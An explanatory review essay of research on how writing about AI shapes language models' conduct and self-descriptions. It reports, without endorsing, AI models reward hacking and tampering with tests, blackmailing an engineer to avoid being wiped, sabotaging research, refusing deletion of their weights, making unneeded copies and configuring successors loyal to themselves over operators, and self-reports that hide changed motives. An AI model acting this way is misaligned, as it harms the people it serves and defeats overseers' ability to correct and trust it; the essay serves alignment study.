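In 2025, Anthropic published an early test by Hu, Wright and colleagues, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model that has to write a program that passes a test might tamper with the test. The researchers further trained models on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. One set of documents described a Claude that cared mainly about reward and often cheated to get it, while the other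 described a Claude that did what users intended and never cheated. Both sets discussed cheating about equally often and neither demonstrated it, so a difference between the models would probably come from what the documents claimed about Claude.

In the largest model, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, while those about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5 per cent. A model from Anthropic's Haiku series changed in the same way. But one mid-sized model did not cheat more often after training on documents about a cheating Claude, and the researchers could not explain why.

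Much of this cheating was mild, such as exaggerating a phone's virtues in a review or filling a description of a painting with pretentious words. Tampering with tests was much rarer. The Haiku model tried it in 0.09 per cent of cases when it had read about a cheating Claude, compared with 0.02 per cent when it had read neither set.

More realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in deception and test tampering, though slight increases in milder cheating remained. Hu and colleagues applied only one kind of post-training at a time, and expected a company's full sequence to weaken the effects further.

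They also ran an experiment that nearly separates the influence of stories from that of rewards. They gave ordinary training to models that had read different documents, and afterward the models showed very little reward-seeking. The researchers then rewarded all of them for cheating in a toy task. Every model cheated more, but those that had read about a cheating Claude sought reward substantially more often than the others. A model's reading may therefore leave a tendency that stays hidden until something rewards it, although one toy task is weak evidence.

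### Four models trained from scratch

Hu and colleagues worked with models that had already finished pretraining, but Turner's worry is about pretraining itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested that worry by pretraining four models and varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

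The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used keywords to remove documents about AI, about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent machine-written documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it share either the developers' goals or, secretly, its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the researchers based the added documents on these questions. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook, and the researchers made no documents for those, so they test whether the effect extends to situations the documents did not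 describe.

Tice and colleagues also trained versions with the added documents included only late in training. They included the documents for some versions during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of training, and for others in a short extra stage at the very end. These late versions were trained on about a tenth as many added documents as the versions that had them throughout. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before and after post-training.

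| Text about AI | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
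| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and mostly persisted through post-training. The same model wrote both sets of questions on similar subjects, so the textbook questions are only a modest test of whether the effect extends to new situations.

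Including documents about misaligned AI throughout training had surprisingly little effect. It raised the model's misalignment rate by 6 points on the article questions and did not raise it on the textbook questions. After post-training, this model was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. That might be right, but the model had already improved sharply at the start of midtraining, while its training data still included these documents, and they have no clear explanation for this.

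When the bad examples came at the end of training, the model chose the misaligned action 74 per cent of the time, and after post-training it was still about 10 points worse than the model trained on ordinary text. In the models trained on the documents throughout, good examples appeared to matter and bad ones appeared to have little effect. The late versions suggest that bad examples can also have a strong effect, depending on when they appear in training.

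The scores near 50 per cent are hard to interpret because a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. So would a model that always picked the first option, since the researchers asked each question in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest position bias, so its score of 45 per cent may partly reflect confusion rather than a negative view of AI. The researchers also reused its pretraining from an earlier project. They could afford to train each version only once, at an estimated cost of $35,000, and chance differences between training runs could account for a gap as small as 6 points.

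### What the two-choice questions measure

In answering the questions, a model chooses an action but doesn't carry it out. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for longer tests in which an AI uses tools and pursues a goal. They describe the questions as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. For the models that had not yet gone through post-training, this is close to the idea that a model is predicting a character, and we can't tell from the results whether it also applies that prediction to itself.

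To check the questions, the researchers gave them to GPT-5.2, a much more capable OpenAI model. It chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time when they told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when they asked what a misaligned AI would choose. This confirms that the misaligned answers are easy to recognise, and shows that a single model can give either set of answers depending on the character it plays.

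One comparison hints that models connect what they read about AI with themselves. After post-training, telling the model trained on ordinary text "You are an AI assistant" raised its rate of misaligned choices from 35 to 41 per cent on the article questions and from 29 to 39 per cent on the textbook ones. The same sentence changed the rate by about 1 percentage point at most in the model that had read little about AI. We would expect this difference if ordinary text had taught the first model to associate AI assistants with bad conduct. But then the rates should have risen most in the models that had read extra documents about misaligned AI, and they rose by less than 4 points or not at all.

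Tice and colleagues also tested whether reading about well-behaved AI protects a model from later bad training. They trained all four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. This happened to all four models, including the one that had read about well-behaved AI. When the researchers instead trained the models further on more than 1.8 million harmless conversations covering coding and multiple-choice questions, each stayed roughly as misaligned as before.

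### Removing bad text or adding good examples

Removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions from 45 to 31 per cent, while adding documents about aligned AI lowered it to 9 per cent. Doing both lowered it to 4 per cent, but post-training erased most of this extra benefit. A developer who has already added documents about aligned AI therefore has little to gain from removing the other text about AI, at least in models of this size.

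The filter was also very broad. It removed any document that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, or that used words such as "robot" and "dangerous" together. For example, it removed a news report about a public discussion of military ethics, which mentioned a robot that looks for land mines. The lower rate shows that ordinary writing about AI, as a whole, led the model to make worse choices. It doesn't show that stories about evil machines were responsible, because the filter also removed neutral and technical writing. To test that, researchers would need to remove only the stories and compare the result with removing an equal amount of neutral text about AI.

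Tice and colleagues think that good examples help more because they show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. A model trained on almost no text about AI has no examples of such a decision. This fits Turner's view that a model can learn about deception without predicting that AIs will deceive.

The result appears to support the proposal that people should write more about good AI, but the kind of writing mattered. Adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn, had much less effect than adding documents based on the test questions. The researchers suggest this may be because novels are mostly plot and scenery, and because small models may not be able to apply a lesson from Huck's story to a question about designing a successor.

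If novels about kind machines had so little effect on these models, novels about treacherous ones may not have had much either. The most harmful writing about AI could then be plain, detailed accounts of AI misconduct, including a good deal of safety research. The comparison isn't exact, though, because these kind AIs were often minor characters, while a treacherous AI is often central to its story.

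The researchers also wrote stories about a virtuous entity with a special symbol for a name, which is similar to Turner's idea of giving a model a new word for itself. When they told the model trained on these stories that it was this entity, it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. However, they had also removed text about AI from the first model's training data, which could explain the improvement.

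### Blackmail in tests

Claude is much more capable than the models Tice and colleagues trained, and Anthropic has tested it in situations where it can act. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In one version, an AI agent with the goal of serving American interests reads emails about a plan to wipe it. The emails also reveal that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

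In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail by Claude 4 models. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, or training in other skills might have had a bad side effect. The safety training might also have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

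The researchers concluded that a gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible for its behavior in the blackmail scenario. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the scenario the model acts by itself and can send emails. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to some of the same chats and made the instructions more varied, models improved faster on tests like this one. The tools were no use for the requests in those chats, so the models apparently benefited just from training in a less familiar setting.

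Their evidence against the other explanations comes partly from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. More of this training made a baseline model behave better. If the safety rewards had been encouraging blackmail, this should not have happened. But the researchers used only tasks about avoiding harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether rewards for skills such as programming could have caused the problem.

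Claude may have fallen back on pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. They tested this with a different scenario, in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of calling it Claude, though it still misbehaved often under its own name.

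When the model played an AI with another name, some of the benefit of safety training disappeared, which suggests that the training had attached good conduct partly to the character called Claude. The result fits better with the idea that a model predicts a character than with the idea that it defends an opinion of itself, since changing the name was enough to change its conduct. But the researchers used only one scenario, and changing the name can't show where the model's expectations about other AIs came from.

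### Stories about good AI

To change those expectations, Kutasov and colleagues generated fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The stories were not about blackmail or any of the other tests. The researchers trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model that had only the chat training.

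The researchers got a larger effect by combining many such stories with documents about the constitution, written to resemble blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The rate fell as they added documents and was still falling at about 350 million tokens.

Some of the stories portrayed what the researchers call good "mental health". In these, the AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narrator describes what the AI thinks and feels. Many were simply about a hard conversation with a user. Kutasov and colleagues reasoned that a model's knowledge of characters comes mostly from human psychology, so an assistant with a healthy character might behave well in other ways too. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3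 to 3.

The researchers do not know whether the AI characters' psychological health made the difference. Any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well, and the extra stories also gave the model more to learn from. A fair test would compare these stories with the same number of stories in which an equally kind AI is anxious and full of self-doubt.

The researchers wanted to know whether models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better also tended to blackmail less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had absorbed it. But training on more documents could improve recall and conduct independently. The researchers also found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a good deal about Claude without fully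 applying it to itself.

### Whether science fiction was the cause

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, but none of their experiments tested this inference. They showed that adding good stories reduced misconduct, which could happen even if bad stories had not caused it. They did not remove bad stories from pretraining to see whether Claude would then behave better.

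The behaviour could also have come from other sources. Blackmail is common in thrillers about people, so a model could have learned to expect a desperate character to use a secret without reading about HAL 9000. Claude might also have worked out that it could use the affair to prevent the wipe, which would have stopped it from pursuing its goal. In a typical example from the tests, the model's reasoning mentions its goal, the threat of being shut down and its leverage over Kyle, but not how AIs usually behave. However, a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it.

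Training without fiction worked at least as well. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant refused temptations much like those in three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. This reduced misconduct across the tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

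The researchers then achieved the same improvement with a very different set of chats, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This set contained only 3 million tokens, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. A model can therefore learn to refuse blackmail by advising other people. Ethical advice worked even though nobody thinks that reading bad advice led Claude to blackmail Kyle, so the success of the stories is weaker evidence that bad stories caused the problem.

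A much better test would be to remove nearly all text about AI from a large model's pretraining data, as Tice and colleagues did with a small model. If the large model still blackmailed Kyle as often, science fiction could not be the main cause of the blackmail.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's tests of this kind. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models from several companies still misbehave in other simulations, for example by secretly altering code or helping a user conceal fraud.

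### Early or late

Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefit of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning and added to its effect. That training was aimed at making the model less harmful, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Training with a different purpose, or training that pushed the model the other way, would be a harder test.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents claiming that helpful, harmless and honest AIs naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassion towards animals, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. This shows that describing AIs as compassionate can make a model's answers more compassionate, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two formats, because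 the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals.

In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, the effect survived far more unrelated training than this. They used over a thousand times as much text about AI, and their model was exposed to it mostly during pretraining.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested timing more directly. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the documents in a pretraining set. Each comment evaluated the text before it against a written set of values, in the voice of the assistant the model would later become. Some models were trained on these comments from the beginning of pretraining and others only near the end, and all received the same post-training.

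Among models with 3 billion parameters, only those trained on the comments from the beginning made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. Removing harmful documents or adding the comments late did not improve these choices. Starting early gave an advantage of about 4 points in a smaller model with less training and 19 points in the larger one. Adding the comments late worked at least as well as starting early for teaching models to resist users who try to trick them into giving harmful answers.

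This seems to conflict with the finding by Tice and colleagues that documents introduced late in training can work very well. Their documents described the kinds of situations covered by the test questions, whereas the comments in the newer study did not address the dilemmas. Late training may teach a model what to do in familiar situations without changing how it handles new ones. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because among the models that Tice and colleagues trained on ordinary text plus good examples, those trained on the examples throughout did best after post-training.

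Minder and colleagues found that the benefit also depended on the assistant's answers in post-training having the same character as the comments. Much of the benefit disappeared when they used ordinary answers instead. The model had apparently learned a character with good values but not that it was supposed to be that character. The comments also differ from stories about AI because the model practises speaking as the assistant rather than only reading about one.

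### When later training disagrees

Post-training examples often fit more than one motive. An assistant that gives a correct answer may care about the truth, or it may want approval, and rewarding the answer encourages both. To address this, Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) proposed *Model Spec Midtraining*, which trains a model on documents about its spec (the developer's description of how it should behave) before showing it examples of good conduct. They found that this can influence what the model learns from the examples.

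Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the approach on models with up to 110 billion parameters. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Some models read documents about AIs that followed a charter, which allocates work by fixed rules and never mentions cost. Others read about AIs that always chose the cheapest crew. All of the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show whether the charter or the price mattered.

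When the researchers later made the two conflict, the largest model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if it had read about charter-following AIs, and chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time if it had read about profit-seeking ones. This is good evidence for one part of Turner's argument, that when later training fits two motives equally well, what a model has read about AI can determine which one it adopts. Hubinger's calculation does not cover this case, because both characters gave the same answers in the later training.

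The effect was fragile, however. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones in which the assistant broke the charter by choosing a cheaper crew, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13 per cent of the time. In the opposite experiment, a model that had read about profit-seeking AIs chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent.

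This is less surprising than it sounds, because those 164 examples, 2 per cent of the total, were the only ones that showed which motive to follow. The other 8,028 fitted both. Even so, a few clear examples outweighed the 190 million tokens the model had read about the charter. A company's post-training data probably contains many accidental examples of this sort, such as the rewarded cheating that Sam Marks described.

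Documents were also a poor substitute for examples. The charter had seven rules, and in another experiment the training examples demonstrated only five. For the other two, reading about the charter raised the largest model's compliance from 19 to 53 per cent and a smaller model's from 26 to 37 per cent. The benefit was even smaller when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed AIs following those two rules. If models learn bad traits the same way, a story that shows an AI lying should do more harm than an essay warning that AIs may lie.

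Baines and colleagues describe similarly mixed results from other groups. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear when they trained models to reason, and saw no clear improvement in more realistic tests. Cho and colleagues (2026) found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist pressure. Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once, and they expect AI companies to have better methods than the published ones they could copy.

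The model that had abandoned the charter discussed it, and claimed to prefer rules to profit, about as often as the model that still followed it. In another experiment, which used reinforcement learning and let the model reason before answering, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheap crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, training had changed the model's conduct but not its account of its own motives, so a developer who only asked it about those motives would not have noticed the change.

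## Experiments that change how a model describes itself

In the trading-ship experiments, further training changed what a model did, but the model still described its motives the same way. Other researchers have changed how a model describes itself, then checked whether it makes different choices.

### Five meanings of "I"

When a language model writes "I", the word could refer to several things. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested five: the model's weights (the file of its parameters), the process now running, the family of models it belongs to, its goal, and its preferences. Their definition of each included when the self would end. For example, a self defined as the weights ends when no copy of them is left, while one defined as the running process ends when that process stops, even if another process continues the conversation.

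Hao and Ho turned each definition into 1,200 short questions and answers about identity. They trained five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on each set separately. Another model checked every answer to make sure it did not state or imply a preference, an intention or a value judgement. The trained models could therefore learn that deleting their weights would end them, but not that this would be bad.

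The researchers then told each model that it was checking records for a service and that someone had proposed a change, such as replacing the model's weights and deleting the old ones. The change would not affect the quality of the model's work, and the operator let the model decide.

Models tended to refuse the change that would end whatever they identified with. Hao and Ho report that these refusals rose by 45 percentage points when models identified with their weights, 52 with the running process, 27 with the family, 8 with their goals and 24 with their preferences. Refusals of other changes mostly stayed about the same or fell.

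They describe these figures as increases over the untrained models, but their results for individual models suggest that they mostly compared each trained model with models trained on the other four definitions. The averages below, calculated from those results, show the two comparisons separately.

| Proposed change | Untrained models refused | Models that identified with it refused | Models that identified with something else refused |
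|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| End the running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Retire the model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Replace the goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Replace the preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

In every row, models refused more often when they identified with the thing at stake than when they identified with something else. But compared with untrained models, refusals clearly rose only for weights, processes and families. The untrained averages are shaky because one model, gpt-oss, usually declined to decide. It decided whether to allow the deletion of its weights in only 9 of 64 attempts. Without gpt-oss, refusals to replace the goal rise by about 15 points, but refusals to replace the preferences still don't.

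A self-description can also make a model easier to change. Models that identified with their family refused to have their weights deleted 5 per cent of the time, versus 53 per cent for untrained models. Models that identified with the running process were an exception, since they also became more reluctant to give up their goal or their family.

These results are good evidence that a self-description can affect a model's choices, but a desire for confirmation isn't needed to explain them. Most human writing treats a person's end as something to avoid, so a model that has learned "I end when my weights are deleted" can combine the two ideas and avoid deletion. Berglund and colleagues had already shown that models can sometimes combine facts from separate documents in this way.

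### Copies and successors

Many systems can share the same weights or goal. Hao and Ho told each model about an identical system running elsewhere and asked whether that system was the model itself. Untrained models almost never answered yes. Models that identified with their weights, goal or preferences answered yes 70 to 83 per cent of the time, while those that identified with the running process never did.

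The models also applied their definitions of themselves when the researchers proposed shutting them down, deleting their weights and giving their work to an identical system. Models that identified with their weights approved 74 per cent of the time, although they had usually refused when no copy would remain. They approved 18 per cent of the time when the replacement was an unrelated system. A general dislike of being shut down would not explain this difference.

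Hao and Ho consider it more worrying that models became more willing to make copies of themselves that had no use. Average approval of such copying rose from 15 per cent in untrained models to between 42 and 53 per cent in those that identified with something that can exist in several places. Approval rose in four of the five models but fell in the fifth, Google's Gemma, from 69 per cent to 12 per cent or less.

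The researchers also asked models to configure a more capable successor. In 96 per cent of cases, untrained models chose a successor that would follow the operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so less than half the time. They chose a successor that would see itself as their continuation about as often, and in 8 to 17 per cent of cases they chose one that would put their own instructions above the operator's.

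Hao and Ho write that these models made the successor their continuation "against the operator's instruction", but the scenario contained no instruction about which configuration to choose and left the choice to the model. The models therefore did not disobey, though choosing a continuation is still worrying.

In another scenario, the models decided which self-description should be most common in a successor's training data. They chose their own 67 to 88 per cent of the time. This looks a little like self-verification, in which people want others to see them as they see themselves, but the successor would be learning what to think about itself, not about the model that chose the description.

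Hao and Ho tested whether models simply wanted to spread their beliefs by letting them give the successor different preferences while teaching it that it *was* its preferences. Models that identified with their preferences chose this option only 3 per cent of the time. They nearly always passed on their own preferences, but so did untrained models. When gpt-oss and Gemma configured a successor for an unrelated system, they also made much the same choices as they had for their own. Some of what looks like a wish to continue may therefore be a tendency to leave settings unchanged.

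In all of these scenarios, the models answered a question and could not act on their answers. Hao and Ho trained each version only once and did not test whether later training would remove the effects. Their five descriptions were also neutral, such as being a file or a process, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model learns that it is deceptive.

### Claiming to be conscious

Chua and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 examples in which an assistant says that it is an AI, that it is conscious and that it has feelings. According to Hao and Ho, several models then expressed related preferences about being shut down or monitored, having their weights deleted, keeping their memories and acting independently. The training had only taught the models to claim consciousness, so this is further evidence that a self-description can affect what a model says it wants.

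Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained models on the same consciousness examples and on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which causes emergent misalignment. When the consciousness training came first, models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but gave harmful answers about as often.

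When the consciousness training came afterwards, the self-ratings and the harmful answers both fell. However, training a model to deny being conscious reduced harmful answers by a similar amount. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that both sets of examples may have restored the ordinary assistant persona, because they show an AI calmly discussing its own nature. If so, the persona mattered more than whether the model claimed to be conscious.

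### What an ordinary self-description leaves out

The experiments described so far trained models to adopt a new self-description. Without such training, models' self-descriptions seem to predict their choices much less well. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) asked ten models to describe themselves, then gave each description to other models as instructions. If a description captured what determines a model's choices, following it should have made the other models' choices more like that model's.

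The researchers compared answers to 110 questions, such as whether a headline should use a memorable rounded figure or the exact one. They scored the similarity of two sets of answers from 0 to 1. Two runs of the same model scored about .98, and unrelated models scored about .89. On average, reading a model's self-description did not make other models' answers more similar to that model's, whether the description was 100 or 2,000 words long.

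The other models could follow instructions well enough, since the similarity rose to about .96 when they received a list of the author's answers. When the researchers first told the author to follow a short policy, its self-description passed on the assigned preferences almost as well as the policy itself. However, the author could have simply restated the policy in its instructions, whereas nobody had written down its usual preferences.

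Even the models that wrote the descriptions chose differently after reading them. The similarity between their new and earlier choices fell from .98 to .92, a slightly larger drop than the one caused by unrelated prose of about the same length. If a model's description of itself had been guiding its choices, reading it again should have made little difference. Babu and colleagues point out that an accurate description can still fail this test, because another model may not know how to apply it. But a developer who edits what a model writes about itself may leave most of its behavior unchanged.

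### When the self-description follows the training

Training a model to behave badly can also give it a bad self-description. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code.

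At each stage, the researchers asked questions likely to provoke harmful answers, on subjects such as fraud and stereotypes, and had another model score the worst of ten replies. They also used several kinds of question to ask the models whether they were harmful or harmless. The table shows averages for the three sizes, on scales from 0 to 1 where higher numbers mean more harm. Before the training, both scores were close to 0.

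| Training material | Harm after bad training | Harm after correction | Self-rating after bad training | Self-rating after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

None of this training included descriptions of the model itself. After a model learned to give wrong answers, it called itself harmful, and after it learned to give right ones, it mostly stopped. In this experiment, training in how to behave therefore seems to have changed the self-description, rather than the other way round. Across 15 versions of the models, self-ratings correlated strongly with harm (.79).

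The models may have rated themselves as harmful without noticing their own misconduct, whereas Kraut's donors may have noticed their generosity. If training on wrong answers makes the assistant more like a malicious character, it would both give harmful advice and call itself harmful, as that character would. The experiment also can't show whether the bad self-rating made the conduct worse. Researchers could test this by correcting only what a misaligned model says about itself and seeing whether its advice improves.

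In the two smaller model sizes, self-ratings fell further than harmfulness did. If the models' bad self-descriptions had resisted change, the self-ratings should have fallen more slowly. The comparison is rough because the harm score used only the worst of ten replies, but it shows no sign of the resistance that Swann would expect from someone sure of a bad self-view.

A model's description of itself doesn't always match its behaviour, however. Weckauff and colleagues trained versions of a different model, Qwen 2.5 32B, each on one of six kinds of bad material. They showed each version descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a badly behaved one and asked which it resembled more. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sporting advice chose the badly behaved AI at least 96 per cent of the time, while those trained on insecure code or bad legal or security advice always chose the well-behaved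 one. Yet the versions trained on bad legal and security advice gave harmful answers about as often as those that chose the badly behaved AI.

The researchers do not know which features of the training material caused this difference. A preliminary look inside the models suggested that the models represent harmful behaviour and self-assessment almost independently, which would explain how one can change without the other. The result means developers can't safely rely on asking a model whether it has become misaligned.

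### Claiming the answers that fit

One test by Weckauff and colleagues produced a result closer to what Swann found in people. They showed each model one of its own answers and an opposite answer written by the untrained version, then asked which it would be more likely to give.

The models that identified as misaligned claimed 88 to 99 per cent of their harmful answers as their own, but claimed their harmless answers no more often than chance. The models that identified as well behaved did the reverse. The one trained on insecure code claimed 97 per cent of its harmless answers and only 14 per cent of its harmful ones.

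People similarly explain away evaluations that don't match their self-views. But the models had no memory of writing either answer, so if a model describes itself as harmless and has to guess which of two answers is its own, the harmless one is the sensible guess. Gregg explains why people believe their critics in the same way, without assuming that they want to keep their self-descriptions. The models also couldn't seek out one kind of answer or avoid the other.

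### A preference for whatever is called "me"

Experiments on self-preference come closer to testing what models favour. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to pair good and bad words with the names of AI systems. When used through its public website, GPT-4o nearly always paired the good words with GPT and the bad ones with its rivals.

GPT-4o's preference for GPT disappeared when the researchers used the programming interface, where the model seemed unable to identify itself. Asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0. When the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, the preference returned. When they told it that it was Gemini or Claude, it favoured that name more than 99 per cent of the time.

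The assigned name also affected how the models judged other things. For example, when GPT-4o was assigned the name ChatGPT, it gave a job candidate who had praised GPT an average of 5.17 out of 7, compared with 4.98 for one who had praised Gemini. When it was assigned the name Gemini, it rated the candidate who had praised Gemini slightly higher. The models favoured the option linked to their assigned name in 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered security software and a medical chatbot.

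This looks more like self-enhancement than self-verification, because the models favoured whatever made their assigned identity look good. But it doesn't rule out self-verification, because even without a name, the models associated words such as "me" with good words. Praise would therefore both flatter the models and confirm their existing associations, as it does with confident people.

One sentence easily changed the models' identity. Swann's theory would not predict much resistance, because these models had little certainty about who they were. A person who is sure of who she is would object if a stranger told her she was someone else, so a better test of resistance would use a model whose developers had thoroughly trained it to know its name.

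Lehr and colleagues doubt that the models were just playing a role, because telling them to be neutral hardly reduced the bias. But a model that continues text in the voice of ChatGPT may still favour ChatGPT because it predicts that the character would do so, even when trying to be fair.

### Essays about Putin

Two of the same researchers had earlier looked for cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about an unrelated subject. They then asked for its true opinion of him and told it not to base its answers on the essay. It rated him much more favourably after praising him and much less favourably after criticising him.

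The researchers recognised that the effect might have little to do with dissonance, since a page of praise makes a model more likely to write further praise. To test this explanation, they ran a second study with 900 conversations. They ordered GPT-4o to write one kind of essay in some conversations, and in others they said it could choose freely but hinted at which kind they needed. In people, having a choice usually increases the effect, because someone who is following orders can blame the person who gave them.

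GPT-4o's opinion also changed more when it had a choice. The gap between its ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays was 4.2 standard deviations with a choice and 3.2 without one. Another model's ratings of the essays suggested that differences in their quality did not explain the larger gap. But the effect was very large even without a choice, whereas people given no choice usually change their opinions little. Much of the effect could therefore come from the essay remaining in the conversation.

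The researchers see the extra effect of choice as a sign of something that works like a human self. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o had learned how people behave after making a choice, either from ordinary writing or from the many published accounts of dissonance experiments. The instructions closely followed those psychologists give human participants.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people confidently give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. The model never copied them when the task appeared routine, but it did so 83 per cent of the time when the instructions named the experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Bose did not test dissonance, and the Putin study did not name the effect being tested, so his result is only a reason for caution in interpreting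 that study.

Even if GPT-4o did show dissonance, that would not be self-verification, because the study measured its opinion of Putin rather than of itself, and one essay changed that opinion.

### Old habits that return

Models sometimes return to earlier behavior after training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that further training tends to erase more of what a model learned in alignment training than of what it learned in pretraining. This effect, which the paper calls elasticity, was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

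The paper's explanation for this depends on the amount of data. What a model learned from the much larger pretraining set changes less when training continues. The same would apply to grammar or the names of capital cities, so the effect doesn't show that a model is defending its original self. Elasticity might help a bad description of AI survive if pretraining had taught it, but it would preserve a good description just as well. To find self-verification, researchers would need to show that a model's beliefs about itself change less than other beliefs it learned from a similar amount of text.

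### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published the most direct test, in which a model with a negative self-description chooses between flattering feedback and feedback that confirms that description. The earlier predictions about self-verification in models therefore remain largely untested.

Some of the models needed for such a test already exist. The version of Qwen that Weckauff and colleagues trained on risky financial advice described itself as misaligned in nearly every run. Researchers could let it choose between questions that invite praise and questions that invite criticism, as Swann, Pelham and Krull did with women in 1989. They could then offer the same choice about another AI with an equally bad record, to check whether the model simply finds criticism more believable.

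Researchers would also need a second model that had learned the same self-description from documents, without being trained to give bad advice. Training on bad advice might lead a model to pick the harsher option in any list, whatever its self-view.
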